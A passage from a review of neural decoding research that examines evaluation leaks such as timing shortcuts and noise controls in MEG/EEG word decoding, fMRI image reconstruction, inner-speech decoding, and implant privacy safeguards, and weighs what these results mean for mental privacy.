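Two months later, *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the same problem in two leading models, including d'Ascoli's. Top-10 accuracy was 63.7% with brain recordings and 63.2% with noise. When each window contained only the word's duration, repeated as a single number, the models still averaged 60.9% on a list of 50 words. When every window contained the same number, accuracy fell to 21.6%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

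Zhang, Li and colleagues found two more leaks. One is that a decoder given one vector per word can count the vectors to learn the sentence's length. This helps it guess the words because short sentences draw on a limited range of them, and a one-word sentence is often "yes" or "okay". To isolate this effect, the researchers first blurred the word durations by moving each window at random by up to two seconds. A decoder given noise still did about as well as one given brain recordings. When they regrouped the same brain recordings into blocks of 50 words, which hid the sentence lengths, accuracy fell from 28.2% to 15.2%.

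The other leak affects decoders that take in a whole sentence at once. Some label each moment of the recording with its position, so the last label reveals how long the sentence lasted. The researchers tested such a decoder on new people who had listened to the same stories as the people in the training data. The phoneme error rate, which counts mistakes in individual speech sounds, was 36% with brain recordings and only 24% with noise. The decoder had in effect memorised the duration of each sentence. It did badly on sentences that were not in the training data with either input.

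### What survives when the leaks are closed

Word timing would be a legitimate clue if a decoder could extract it from the brain signal, but so far this doesn't work well. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained word detectors that found 60.9% of word onsets to within 50 milliseconds, but their specificity was only 42.9%, so they also raised many false alarms. Sentence onsets were no easier to find, with 51.2% detected. Even when the researchers simulated a detector of sentence boundaries with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the decoder got more than 80% of phonemes wrong.

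They then closed all three leaks by cutting the recordings at regular intervals, regardless of where words or sentences began. In two of the three datasets, brain recordings scored hardly better than noise at picking words from a list. In the third, LibriBrain, the recordings kept a small advantage over noise. Whole-sentence decoding was inaccurate in every dataset and did not consistently beat noise.

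This is a harder test than decoding words separately, because the decoder no longer receives each word's start time. Together with the 9.5% that Jayalath and Parker Jones measured, the result suggests that MEG carries a modest amount of information about a heard word, but that current decoders can use it only if someone marks the right moment in the recording.

Matching longer stretches of sound works better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues audited this method in *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (May 2026). They first tested a setup where the inputs varied in length, and a decoder fed noise picked the right next token (a word or part of one) 66.3% of the time, which shows how large a leak can be. They then decoded three-second windows separately and made sure that no sound appeared in both training and test data, and accuracy on noise fell to near chance. With real MEG, the decoder's first choice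 was right 44% of the time among 1,464 audio clips in one dataset and 22% among 825 clips in another. Its results on an EEG dataset were near chance.

This supports the earlier Meta result on matching recordings to known sounds, at least for MEG. Most of the remaining errors came from confusing one sentence with another. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues restricted the choice to clips from the correct sentence, accuracy doubled to 88%.

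### Decoders that receive the preceding words

An older flaw affects EEG systems that generate sentences with a language model. Suppose the true sentence is "she left her keys at home" and the decoder has reached the last word. In real use, it would have only its own earlier predictions to build on. Researchers instead supply the true words so far, "she left her keys at", a practice called teacher forcing. A language model can often predict "home" from these words without any brain signal. Researchers also replace each wrong word with the right one before the next prediction, so mistakes never accumulate.

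Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words as it predicts each new one, is a normal way to train a language model, but it makes a test almost meaningless. In 2024 Jo and colleagues showed that EEG-to-text models tested this way scored about as well on noise as on real EEG. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, the finding led to calls for every study to report a noise baseline. The finding matters for privacy because an observer who could supply the preceding words would already know most of what the person had heard or read.

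### A noise control can also mislead

A noise control should remove the brain signal but preserve everything else that the decoder receives. The noise therefore has to replace the continuous recording before the program cuts it into windows. If researchers instead generate new noise for every window, neighbouring windows no longer overlap, and the control removes the leak it should expose. In the experiments by Jayalath and Parker Jones, noise generated separately for each window scored 5.8%. Anyone who ran only that control would have concluded that most of the 22.3% came from the brain.

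The result also depends on whether researchers train the decoder on noise or only test it on noise. A decoder trained on real recordings may make confident but meaningless predictions when given noise, and these can override the language model's sensible guesses. The system then scores worse than the language model would alone, which makes the brain signal look more useful than it is. A test should therefore also score the language model by itself.

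### Separate words, repeated recordings

Jayalath and Parker Jones also built SimpleB2T, a decoder without the timing leak. It decodes each word separately, with a network a tenth the size of d'Ascoli's. When a word has several recordings, it averages their vectors and gives the result more weight if the recordings agree. A language model then helps choose the sentence through a weighted sum like the one in the first version of Brain2Qwerty. Here they also tell the language model in its prompt that a patient is making a short request to hospital staff.

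The main test used 100 sentences, such as "Can you wash my face?", with a vocabulary of 92 words. The researchers assembled these sentences from the MEG responses to single words in the audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences their volunteer had heard, so nobody heard the test sentences themselves during the recordings. The decoder also received the start time of each word and the number of words in each sentence.

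| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Five recordings of each word, no language model | 74.3% |
| One recording of each word, with language model | 65.6% |
| Five recordings of each word, with language model | 36.6% |
| Noise, with language model | 97.1% |
| Five recordings assigned to the wrong words, with language model | 88.3% |

The brain recordings and the language model are equally poor alone but good together, because they help with different words. The language model is best at small grammatical words, while the recordings help more with verbs. By contrast, five recordings did not improve d'Ascoli's decoder. With the language model, its error rate was 79.4%, worse than that of the language model alone.

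The noise row shows the problem described above. Five recordings appear to reduce the error rate by 60 percentage points compared with noise, but they reduce it by 37 points compared with the language model alone, and a single recording reduces it by only 8. The system decoded 6.4% of the sentences perfectly with one recording per word and 26% with five.

### Why an observer could not do the same

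The word timings came from the audio the volunteer was listening to. An observer who has that audio already knows the words. Without it, as is always the case with inner speech, the observer would have to find the start of each word in the brain signal, which current detectors do badly.

Repeated recordings are just as hard to get, since a passing thought occurs only once. The same word may come up again, but an observer could average five responses to "water" only by already knowing that they were responses to "water", which is what the decoder is supposed to determine. An interrogator could play the same word to a prisoner five times, but decoding the responses would reveal only the word the interrogator had played.

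The prompt also supplies information. When the researchers replaced the description of the hospital setting with the single word "Sentence:", the error rate rose from 36.6% to 55.2%. An observer might be able to guess the topic of a conversation, but would rarely know that it used only 92 words.

A patient who wants to communicate could meet all these conditions by attempting one word at a time after a signal and repeating each word. SimpleB2T is therefore more promising as a communication aid than as a surveillance tool, although Jayalath and Parker Jones have so far tested it only on heard speech.

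### Which results does this change?

The timing leak affects seven of the nine datasets in the d'Ascoli study. It also casts doubt on one of the study's results, in which top-10 accuracy on one dataset rose to nearly 80% when the researchers averaged eight predictions for the same word. Averaging reduces noise in the brain signal, but it also gives a better estimate of how long the word usually lasts.

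Several later systems and benchmarks use the same overlapping windows. One of the most recent, RUNE (Yang and Duan, 2026, *Technical Report on RUNE*), reaches 64.1% top-10 accuracy on a list of 50 words, 17 percentage points above an earlier system's published score. It processes up to 50 overlapping windows together, which Yang and Duan acknowledge exposes timing cues. None of the 20 variants they list replaces the recordings with noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues got 63.2% from noise in a similar test, so RUNE's improvement may come partly from better use of the timing cues.

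The Texas fMRI decoder estimates word onsets from brain activity, so this leak has no obvious way to affect it. However, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues, nobody has yet checked whether fMRI decoders have similar leaks. The first version of Brain2Qwerty passed its noise control, as the previous section described.

The evidence for version 2 is less direct. Zhang, Levy and colleagues mention no noise control in their abstract, and Madishetty mentions none in describing their experiments. Those experiments removed or replaced the language model, which shows how much it adds to the encoder's output but not what the whole system would score without a brain signal. Jayalath and Parker Jones did not test version 2 either. In their survey, Yang and colleagues treat the question as open when a control is missing, and that seems right here.

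There are still good reasons to think that most of version 2's accuracy comes from the brain. *Text Without Typing* reports that version 2 needs no keystroke times and finds word boundaries from the spaces it decodes. The length of a recording might reveal roughly how long the typed sentence was, but it could hardly reveal the letters, and the encoder gets about 72% of the characters right before any language model is used. Running the system on noise of the same lengths as the recordings would show how much of the final score Qwen3 could get by guessing.

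## How well can seen and imagined pictures be decoded?

A decoder can now use an fMRI scan to produce a recognisable version of the photograph a volunteer is looking at, often with the right objects in roughly the right places. One hour of scans from the volunteer is enough to calibrate the decoder if researchers have already trained it on many hours of scans from other people. Imagined pictures are harder to decode, and the evidence that decoders can recover them is much weaker. In both cases, the image generator, not the brain, supplies some of the detail, just as a language model can write a fluent sentence from a useless brain recording.

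### From a scan to a picture

In 2019 researchers in Kyoto used a neural network to reconstruct pictures from fMRI. The results looked more like abstract paintings than photographs, according to Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan*, although people could still match them to the originals. A few years later, researchers produced photographic results by connecting their decoders to AI image generators.

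The usual method has two steps. Volunteers look at thousands of photographs in the scanner, and the decoder learns to predict each photograph's features from the activity it evokes. Features are numbers that an existing image model computes from a picture. Many decoders use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which gives similar numbers to pictures with similar content. The simplest decoder is a weighted sum:

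ẑ = W r + b

Here *r* lists the activity of every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) in the visual areas, and ẑ is the predicted set of features. Training adjusts W and b so that ẑ is close to the features of the photograph on the screen.

In the second step, a diffusion model turns ẑ into a picture. Diffusion models learn by removing noise that researchers have added to photographs. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, while ẑ steers it towards particular features. If ẑ indicates a brown dog on grass, the model still has to fill in details such as the individual blades of grass. The picture will be just as detailed if ẑ is wrong and the animal was really a horse.

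### How Brain-IT works

Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel built *Brain-IT*, one of the most accurate picture decoders, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026. They trained it on the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs in a powerful 7-tesla scanner, over as many as 40 hours.

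Most earlier decoders compress a whole scan into a single list of numbers, which makes it hard to reuse what they have learned from one brain on another. Brain-IT works with individual voxels. Each has its own vector, which describes the kind of image content it responds to. Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* explains that some voxels respond to edges or textures and others to categories such as faces. The program uses such vectors to sort about 40,000 voxels per person into 128 clusters that everyone shares. Voxels in the same cluster do similar work, even if they sit in different places in different people. (Grouping voxels by their position instead gave slightly worse scores on seven of eight measures.)

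A transformer then combines the clusters and predicts two sets of features for many small patches of the picture. The semantic features come from CLIP and describe what the picture contains. The structural features come from VGG, an older image-recognition network, and describe shapes, colours and positions.

Brain-IT uses the structural features first, to make a rough picture. An untrained network draws an image *I*, and the program adjusts the network until the VGG features of its drawing, V(I), are as close as possible to the predicted ones, v̂:

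minimise ‖V(I) − v̂‖²

The diffusion model starts from this rough picture with some noise added, rather than from pure noise. This keeps much of the layout, while the semantic features steer the model towards the right objects. Finally, another image generator sharpens the result. In one example it repaired a cat's eyes, which shows how much a generator can improve a picture using only what it has learned about how cats look.

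Beliy and colleagues also trained the system on about 120,000 photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner. An encoding model predicted the brain activity that each of these photographs would have evoked.

### One hour from a new person

To adapt Brain-IT to someone new, the researchers fit only the vectors for that person's voxels. They compared Brain-IT with MindEye2, a leading system from 2024, on two scores. Pixel correlation compares the reconstruction with the original photograph point by point, and a perfect copy scores 1. Two-way identification measures how often the reconstruction is closer to the original photograph than to another one, so guessing scores 50%.

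| Decoder | Data from the target person | Pixel correlation | Two-way identification, using CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 93.0% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 79.2% |
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | 0.386 | 96.4% |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 0.331 | 93.0% |

With one hour of training data, Brain-IT matches MindEye2 trained on 40 hours, though it scores slightly higher on some of the six other measures and slightly lower on the rest. With 15 minutes of data, Beliy and colleagues produced recognisable pictures of what one participant saw. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) attempts to decode people who supply no training data.

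The shorter scanning time matters for privacy because a person would have to return willingly for months to complete 40 hours, while one hour could fit into a single appointment. However, the "new" people came from the same dataset as everyone else, so they shared the same scanner, procedure and kinds of photographs. Decoding someone scanned in an ordinary hospital might require more than an hour of data.

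MIT Technology Review covered the results in October 2026. In comments that Corky (2026) reposted in *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool*, Tommy Sprague, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called them "very impressive" but worried about any way to extract people's thoughts "surreptitiously". Brain-IT can't do that, since its volunteers lay in a scanner and looked at the photographs they were given.

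### What a 96% score leaves out

The problem is further from solved than a two-way score of 96.4% makes it look. At that score, the wrong photograph wins 3.6% of comparisons, so with 1,000 test photographs, an average of about 36 wrong ones are closer to each reconstruction than the right one is.

Beliy and colleagues warn that two-way scores are misleading in this way, and also report a harder test in which the program had to pick the right photograph out of all 1,000. For one participant, Brain-IT succeeded 39% of the time and MindEye2 24%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The scans therefore contain a lot of information about the photograph, but both programs still chose the wrong one more than half the time. When Brain-IT fails, it often gets the content right and the layout wrong, or the reverse.

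### Does the picture come from the brain or the generator?

The most serious criticism of picture decoding came from Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues in Kyoto, in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024). They tested recent methods that were developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset and use text features to guide a diffusion model. The methods performed poorly on another dataset, in which the test pictures came from categories absent from the training pictures.

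This suggests that the decoders partly work by sorting brain activity into familiar categories. If a decoder can tell only that someone is looking at a giraffe, the diffusion model will draw a typical giraffe, probably standing in dry grass near a tree. If the test photograph shows a similar scene, the reconstruction will look very accurate, even though the decoder identified only the animal.

Two-way tests can't rule this out. In a test with 1,000 photographs in 20 equal categories, a decoder that always identified the category but recovered nothing else would choose the right photograph over all 950 from other categories and, on average, over half of the 49 others in its own. That gives a two-way score of 97.5%, higher than Brain-IT's. But if the decoder had to pick the exact photograph from all 1,000, it would have to guess among the 50 in the right category and would be right only 2%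 of the time.

Brain-IT scored much higher, 39%, on the same kind of test. A decoder that identified only each picture's category would need to distinguish about 390 equally sized categories to do as well, so Brain-IT must recover much finer distinctions than "giraffe" or "kitchen".

How realistic the picture looks is no help at all. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) explains why in terms of probability. A reconstruction is genuine if it carries information from this particular brain recording, and spurious if its content comes from the generator or the category alone. Passing a test changes the odds that it is genuine as follows:

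odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | genuine) / P(pass | spurious)

Diffusion models make genuine and spurious reconstructions look about equally realistic, so passing a test of realism doesn't change the odds that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to identify the right picture among 100 similar ones, a genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, so a pass would multiply those odds by 90. The pictures have to be similar because otherwise a decoder could pass by knowing only the category.

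Hand-picked examples are weak evidence too. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on imagined pictures, reports that researchers have produced convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by generating many pictures and keeping the best. The review uses a null-signal control, the picture version of the noise control in the previous section, to estimate how much the output depends on the brain.

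Brain-IT's rough pictures partly address the criticism because they are made without a diffusion model. Adding the diffusion model makes the pictures more realistic but less accurate point by point, with pixel correlation falling from 0.438 to 0.386. It also raises two-way identification from 86% to 96%, mainly because the semantic features add information about what the objects are.

None of this shows that Brain-IT would work on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Shirakawa and colleagues concluded that text features alone can't specify what a picture looks like, and Brain-IT avoids that weakness by using image features. But Beliy and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset, so it still needs a test with entirely new categories. The system could mislead an observer by turning something unusual into a convincing picture of something ordinary.

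Having a decoder answer questions about a picture may be a better test than having it redraw the picture, because answers are easier to mark right or wrong than an image that is merely plausible. In May 2026 the Weizmann team introduced Brain-IT-VQA, which answers questions about what a person has seen. According to The Brief's *Reading minds to answer questions about what people see* (2026), the team wrote 20 carefully controlled questions for each image. A language model could guess some answers, such as that the sky is blue, so the score has to be compared with what the model achieves without a scan.

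### Pictures within seconds

Decoding used to take hours or days after the scan. Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, adapted MindEye2 to work while the person is still in the scanner. They trained it on data from seven people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, then added one hour of data from a new participant at Princeton University, Iyer himself. In a later session, he looked at new photographs while keeping his eyes on a small red dot.

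The researchers showed reconstructions during a live session, then replayed the recordings to measure how accuracy depends on speed. The table shows how often the decoder picked the right photograph out of 50. Guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

| Analysis | Typical delay | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full analysis, three views of each photograph averaged | About a day | 90% |
| Full analysis, one view | About a day | 76% |
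| After the scanning run ends | 2.7 minutes | 66% |
| Slower live analysis | 36 seconds | 58% |
| Fastest live analysis | 14.5 seconds | 36% |

Even the fastest version had to wait about 8 seconds for the blood response to build up, then took another 4.6 seconds to draw the picture. A new photograph appeared every 4 seconds, so the responses overlapped, and later measurements helped the program separate them.

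The decoder's predicted features were a better guide to what the participant had seen than the pictures it produced. In the fastest version, the decoder used those features to choose between two photographs with 91% accuracy, while two-way identification from the finished picture using CLIP was only 63% accurate. An observer with a short list of possibilities could therefore learn more by skipping the picture.

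Live decoding would let an interrogator choose the next picture according to the response to the last one, but the type of scanner may matter more. The Princeton scanner has a strength of 3 tesla, like those in tens of thousands of hospitals and universities, and the system worked there after learning mostly from 7-tesla data. This is better evidence than Brain-IT's that one hour can be enough in a new setting, although it comes from one highly motivated researcher. (Iyer and colleagues did repeat their main findings with the eighth person from the original dataset, whom they had left out of the training.)

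### Describing a video from memory

Tomoyasu Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025) describes a method that turns brain activity into a written description instead of a picture. Six people watched 2,196 short videos in an fMRI scanner and later recalled videos, according to Particle.news' *Mind-Captioning Study Turns fMRI Signals Into Coherent Text Descriptions*.

A linear decoder first converts brain activity into the features that the language model DeBERTa-large computes from captions of the videos. The program then generates text from these features and revises it repeatedly, much like the MEG decoder trained on Sherlock Holmes stories.

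Particle.news reports that the descriptions identified the right video about 50% of the time when people were watching. When people were recalling videos, the best participants reached nearly 40% on a list of 100, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The drop from watching to recalling is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the recall figure covers only the best participants. Particle.news also gives the length of the list only for recall.

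Still, this result matters more for mental privacy than any reconstruction of a photograph on a screen, because a camera can record what someone is watching but not what they remember. The program also writes its description without the list, which is needed only for scoring. An observer could therefore read the text without knowing which videos were possible, but would then have no easy way to check it.

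The descriptions remained usable when Horikawa left out the brain's language regions, according to The Brighter Side's *AI-powered ‘mind captioning’ tool turns brain activity into clear text*. The method therefore doesn't depend on people silently putting the scene into words, so its success is little evidence of whether inner speech can be decoded.

Horikawa (2025) urges caution on two points in *Mind Captioning*, a set of questions and answers about the study. First, the descriptions include relationships between things, such as who is doing what to whom, but biases in the language model or the data may have influenced these relationships. For example, if people usually ride horses, a decoder that detects only a person, a horse and riding will nearly always describe the person as riding the horse. Second, the study tested only deliberate recall, so the method may not work on dreams or a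 wandering mind, which people have the least control over.

### Pictures that people only imagine

Most picture decoders are trained only on pictures that people see. Researchers can use NSD-Imagery, an extension of the Natural Scenes Dataset, to test these decoders on imagined pictures without further training. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) explains that the eight people from the original dataset returned to the scanner, where letters cued them to imagine particular pictures. These included simple geometric patterns, complex natural scenes and ideas prompted by a word. Each person completed 576 trials.

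Imagining a picture usually produces a weaker response in the visual areas than seeing it, and this makes spurious reconstruction more likely. *Seeing Without Seeing* describes what happens as the output depends less and less on the brain signal:

G(ẑ) → G(typical features of the category)

Here G is the image generator. The picture becomes more like a standard example of its category but stays as sharp and realistic as before. Anyone can compare the reconstruction of a seen photograph with the original, but only the person in the scanner knows what an imagined picture looked like, and even they may have pictured it vaguely. A detailed reconstruction of an imagined scene could therefore contain more detail than the person imagined.

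How researchers choose and score their results can add to the problem. *Seeing Without Seeing* mentions a reanalysis of one published imagery result that raised concerns about selective reporting of several runs and about circular evaluation, in which the decoder is judged by a standard that favours its own method. The review doesn't treat the reanalysis as conclusive by itself, but these concerns are a good reason to trust a test like Horikawa's, with 100 candidates and a known chance level, more than a selection of impressive pictures.

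Even a perfect score on these tests would not amount to reading private mental images, because in both NSD-Imagery and the mind-captioning study, researchers chose what people should picture and the volunteers cooperated. This is at most an early form of stage 3. A convincing test of that stage would let people choose the images themselves. Researchers are starting to vary the prompts, and *AVID* (2026) provides fMRI recordings of mental images evoked by sounds.

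### Why EEG and MEG lag behind

fMRI is better suited to pictures because the visual cortex is laid out somewhat like a map, in which neighbouring parts of a scene activate neighbouring tissue. A scanner with a precision of a few millimetres can pick up much of this layout. EEG, which blurs activity over several centimetres, loses most of it.

Iyer and colleagues cite MEG and EEG studies that averaged 12 to 80 views of each picture to get a reliable signal, whereas their own decoder needed only one. If the noise varies independently from view to view, averaging *n* views divides it by √n, so 12 views reduce it by a factor of about 3.5 and 80 views by a factor of about 9.

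Someone wearing a headset in daily life would not look at the same scene 80 times while keeping their eyes still. As with repeated words, an observer who controlled the screen would already know what was on it.

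## Can inner speech be decoded, and can a person block a decoder?

Computers can turn sentences that a person says silently into text using signals from implanted electrodes, though they get between one word in seven and one word in two wrong. Results without surgery are much weaker. The Texas fMRI decoder recovered some of the meaning of stories that volunteers silently told themselves, but decoders using EEG and MEG have barely been able to tell five silently spoken words apart.

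People can often spoil an attempt to decode their thoughts by thinking about something else, but they have to know about the attempt and do this during the recording.

### The labelling problem

When volunteers listen to a story, the audio gives researchers the words and timing they need to train a decoder, but nothing provides these for inner speech. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) describes the problem as circular, because getting an exact record of someone's inner monologue would require a device that reads minds, and building that device would require the record.

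Researchers have three partial ways out.

| Method | What the volunteer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cued repetition | Silently says a given word at a signal | The recording also contains the response to the cue |
| Free choice, reported afterwards | Chooses a word, thinks it, then reports it | Nobody knows exactly when the thought occurred, or whether the report is true |
| Silent reading | Reads words on a screen | The recording also contains the response to seeing the letters |

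Experiments that let volunteers choose what to say in their heads come closest to private thought, but the timing of the thought is uncertain. A volunteer who truthfully reports having thought "I like bananas" may have done so 400 or 1,500 milliseconds before the report. The useful part of an EEG or MEG signal changes within tens of milliseconds, so a decoder trained on the wrong time window learns to connect the words with unrelated activity.

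Cued repetition fixes the timing but can make a decoder look better than it is. Csaky (2023), in *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, describes a MEG study by Dash and colleagues that identified, with up to 93% accuracy, which of five phrases people were imagining. But the volunteers had perceived each phrase immediately before imagining it. Marquardt and colleagues point out that the decoder may have used leftover activity from perceiving the phrase, or activity from preparing to say it. *Mind captioning* raises a similar concern about the written prompts that told people which video to recall.

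Both inner-speech methods are also slow and boring, so volunteers lose concentration. Researchers can't tell from the data when this happens, so a recording labelled "thirsty" may come from someone who was thinking about something else.

### Five words and 20,000 attempts

In *Towards decoding inner speech from EEG and MEG*, Csaky, van Es and colleagues (2025) tested whether many repetitions could make up for a weak signal. Csaky's earlier doctoral thesis describes what appear to be the same experiments in detail. The vocabulary was five words that a paralysed patient might need: help, hungry, tired, pain and thirsty.

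Three volunteers read one of the words and then silently repeated it four times, at signals one second apart. At unpredictable points, they instead chose a different word from the list, said it silently at four signals, and reported it by pressing a button. One volunteer returned for ten EEG sessions. Together, the three produced about 16,000 inner-speech trials with EEG and 4,000 with MEG.

The decoders were 30 to 40% accurate at identifying words that people were reading, compared with 20% by chance. For inner speech, they did little better than chance. When one volunteer chose the words freely, accuracy exceeded 25% in only three of the ten EEG sessions, and none of these results was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, if each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, ten sessions containing no information would still produce at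 least one "significant" result 40% of the time.

A decoder trained on the three best sessions reached 33%, but the same method applied to all ten sessions reached only 23.2%. Csaky warns that the higher figure may be inflated, because those three sessions were chosen for their good results and many other methods had already been tried, including several kinds of neural network and aligning the timing of different trials.

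Even the reading result is weak evidence that thought can be decoded. The decoders relied mainly on sensors over the visual areas, and for the volunteer with the clearest results, the most useful activity came about 150 milliseconds after a word appeared. Each word always looked the same, so the decoder could have learned the brain's response to the shape of "pain" without detecting anything about its sound or meaning. The team had hoped to test whether a decoder trained on reading would work on inner speech, but couldn't because it had been unable to decode inner speech.

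EEG may still contain some trace of inner speech despite this failure. In *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram Distinguish the Content of Inner Speech* (2025), 129 people silently said a syllable at a precise moment while hearing one that either matched it or didn't. Their EEG responses differed between the two conditions. But the experimenters set the timing of the thought and supplied a sound to compare it with, and detecting a difference between conditions is much easier than decoding the content of a single thought.

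### Forty-nine hours of silent reading

Marquardt and colleagues concluded that no inner-speech experiment could produce enough training data, so they used reading as a substitute. One person read Sherlock Holmes stories for almost 49 hours while wearing 19 dry EEG electrodes. About 240,000 words appeared one at a time, in randomly changing colours, fonts, sizes and spacing so that the decoder couldn't memorise what each word looked like.

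For each word, the decoder compared a short stretch of EEG with language-model vectors for 512 word presentations from the same passage. The researchers then measured how much the EEG improved top-10 accuracy:

gain = accuracy with each word's own EEG − accuracy with the EEG shuffled among the words

The shuffled score shows how well the decoder could do by favouring common words such as "the". Because all the candidates come from one passage, the decoder also can't score well by recognising only the topic.

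In the simplest version, which decoded each word separately, without context, the EEG raised the share of words for which the right answer was in the top ten by an average of 7.5 percentage points. This version looked at one half-second window at a time, so it couldn't use the gaps between words, which had inflated the scores of many decoders for heard speech.

A more complex version used a transformer and vectors that reflected the preceding text. Its gain was 7.8 points, but 2.7 of these came from each word's position in the text, which requires no brain signal. The researchers found this by withholding the EEG from the trained model and scoring it again. They caution that all their figures are upper bounds, because they used the same data to choose the best stage of training and to report the scores.

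The study is good evidence that a simple headset can pick up some information about individual words, at least from one very practised reader, and accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of data used. It is much weaker evidence that a headset can pick up thoughts.

First, letters on a screen cause a visual response that inner speech lacks. Removing the four electrodes nearest the areas that process written words reduced the average gain from 9.2 to 6.3 points. The remaining signal could still be visual, since the skull spreads activity across the scalp. Using random fonts doesn't rule this out either, because "elephant" is longer than "cat" in every font.

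The second is timing. The screen shows exactly when each word appears. Randomly shifting the training windows by up to 100 milliseconds reduced the gain by 39%. For a thought that someone reports afterwards, the timing uncertainty can be ten times as large.

Marquardt and colleagues plan to test whether a decoder trained on people reading also works on people listening. If it does, it must be detecting something other than the shapes of letters. They would try it on inner speech only if it passes this test.

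### Training on heard speech

The Texas team avoided the labelling problem by training its fMRI decoder on heard speech and testing it on imagined speech. The volunteers memorised a new story and narrated it in their heads, according to The Scientist's *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?* The Decoder reports that the generated text matched the imagined stories significantly better than chance.

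This is the best evidence so far that a machine outside the head can recover continuous inner speech. The slowness of fMRI may even have helped, because the blood response lasts for several seconds and changes little if a word comes half a second early. But the volunteers recited a rehearsed text in order and in full sentences, so the result is only an early form of stage 3.

A 2021 fMRI study by Parker Jones and Voets, which Csaky describes, gave its one volunteer more freedom. Its decoder, trained on syllables that the volunteer silently read or repeated, identified speech sounds with high accuracy when the volunteer freely imagined syllables. This shows that a decoder trained with labels from a controlled task can also work on content the volunteer chooses, although separate syllables are much simpler than a train of thought.

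Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026) tried a similar approach with MEG in *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*. They had 17 musicians, who are good at keeping time, memorise two melodies and two passages from the poem *A Visit from St. Nicholas*. The musicians listened to each piece ten times and imagined it ten times, with a clock-like display to keep them in time.

One model learned to convert a brain recording of imagined speech into the recording that hearing the same passage would produce. A second model, trained only on recordings of people listening, then ranked 76 words from a poem. The correct word ranked higher than expected by chance for every person tested, although neither model was trained on that person's data.

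The converted recordings contained only a little information. The researchers identified which of the four pieces a person had heard with 72% accuracy. For imagined pieces, accuracy was 30% without conversion and 34% with it, compared with 25% for guessing.

The method also needs more labels than the term "zero-shot" suggests. Although the word decoder never trained on imagined speech, the conversion model learned from paired recordings of people imagining and hearing the same passage, so the researchers had to know what people were imagining. Everyone also imagined the same passages at the same pace, so a decoder that detected only how much time had passed, perhaps from the brain's response to the clock, could rank some of the right words highly. Maghsoudi and Shamma compare their word rankings with a chance level calculated from the length of the list, which doesn't rule this out. Recording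 people who watched the clock without imagining anything would be a better control.

### What implants show about inner speech

Researchers can use implants to check whether the problem lies in inner speech itself or in recording it from outside the head. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with severe speech impairments who had electrodes in the motor cortex. In areas linked to speech, a word usually produced a similar pattern of activity whether the person tried to say it, imagined it, heard it or read it, but the pattern was weaker when the person wasn't trying to speak.

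This similarity also eases the labelling problem. The researchers trained decoders on recordings of attempted speech, plus at most an hour of sentences that people said silently on cue. Three participants then used the decoders in real time.

| Vocabulary | Participants | Word error rate for inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 3 | 14%, 24% and 33% |
| 125,000 words | 2 | 26% to 54% |

Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance. Someone who agreed to an implant that decodes their attempts to speak might therefore reveal words they meant to keep private.

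Kunz and colleagues looked for this kind of leak in tasks where they never mentioned inner speech. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and reproduced it with a joystick. The researchers decoded all three directions with above-chance accuracy, probably because the participant was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". They couldn't when the participant had only one arrow to remember, or when the sequence appeared as a line drawing, which is easier to remember as a picture. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise during each count.

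Free thought was much harder to decode. When the researchers asked people to think about a favourite film quote, for example, the decoder produced more words than when they asked people to clear their minds. But the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The team didn't publish it because they couldn't tell whether it represented what participants had thought.

These results show that inner speech produces a detectable pattern for each word, so the failures with EEG and MEG more likely come from weak signals and poor labels than from the absence of a pattern. Better sensors might still not be enough to decode private thought in general, because not all thought consists of words. Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding may only ever work for clearly verbal activities, such as counting, rehearsing a list or recalling song lyrics.

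### Safeguards against accidental decoding

Kunz and colleagues also tested two ways to stop an implant from revealing private speech. The first is for people who communicate by trying to speak. The researchers trained a decoder on attempted and inner speech, but labelled the inner speech as silence. The decoder could learn to ignore inner speech because an attempt to speak adds a separate signal, which they call "motor intent", to the pattern for each word. It remained about as accurate on attempted speech, though the team tested the decoder only on stored recordings.

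The second safeguard, for people who prefer to communicate by inner speech, keeps the decoder locked until the user thinks of a password. The researchers wanted a long and unusual phrase, and chose "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", according to The New York Times (2025). In real-time tests with one participant, the system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether the person had thought of the password.

Both methods protect users from accidental decoding, but not from other people. The lock is part of the software, so a manufacturer, hacker or government that controls the software could remove it, or retrain the decoder on the inner speech it was trained to ignore.

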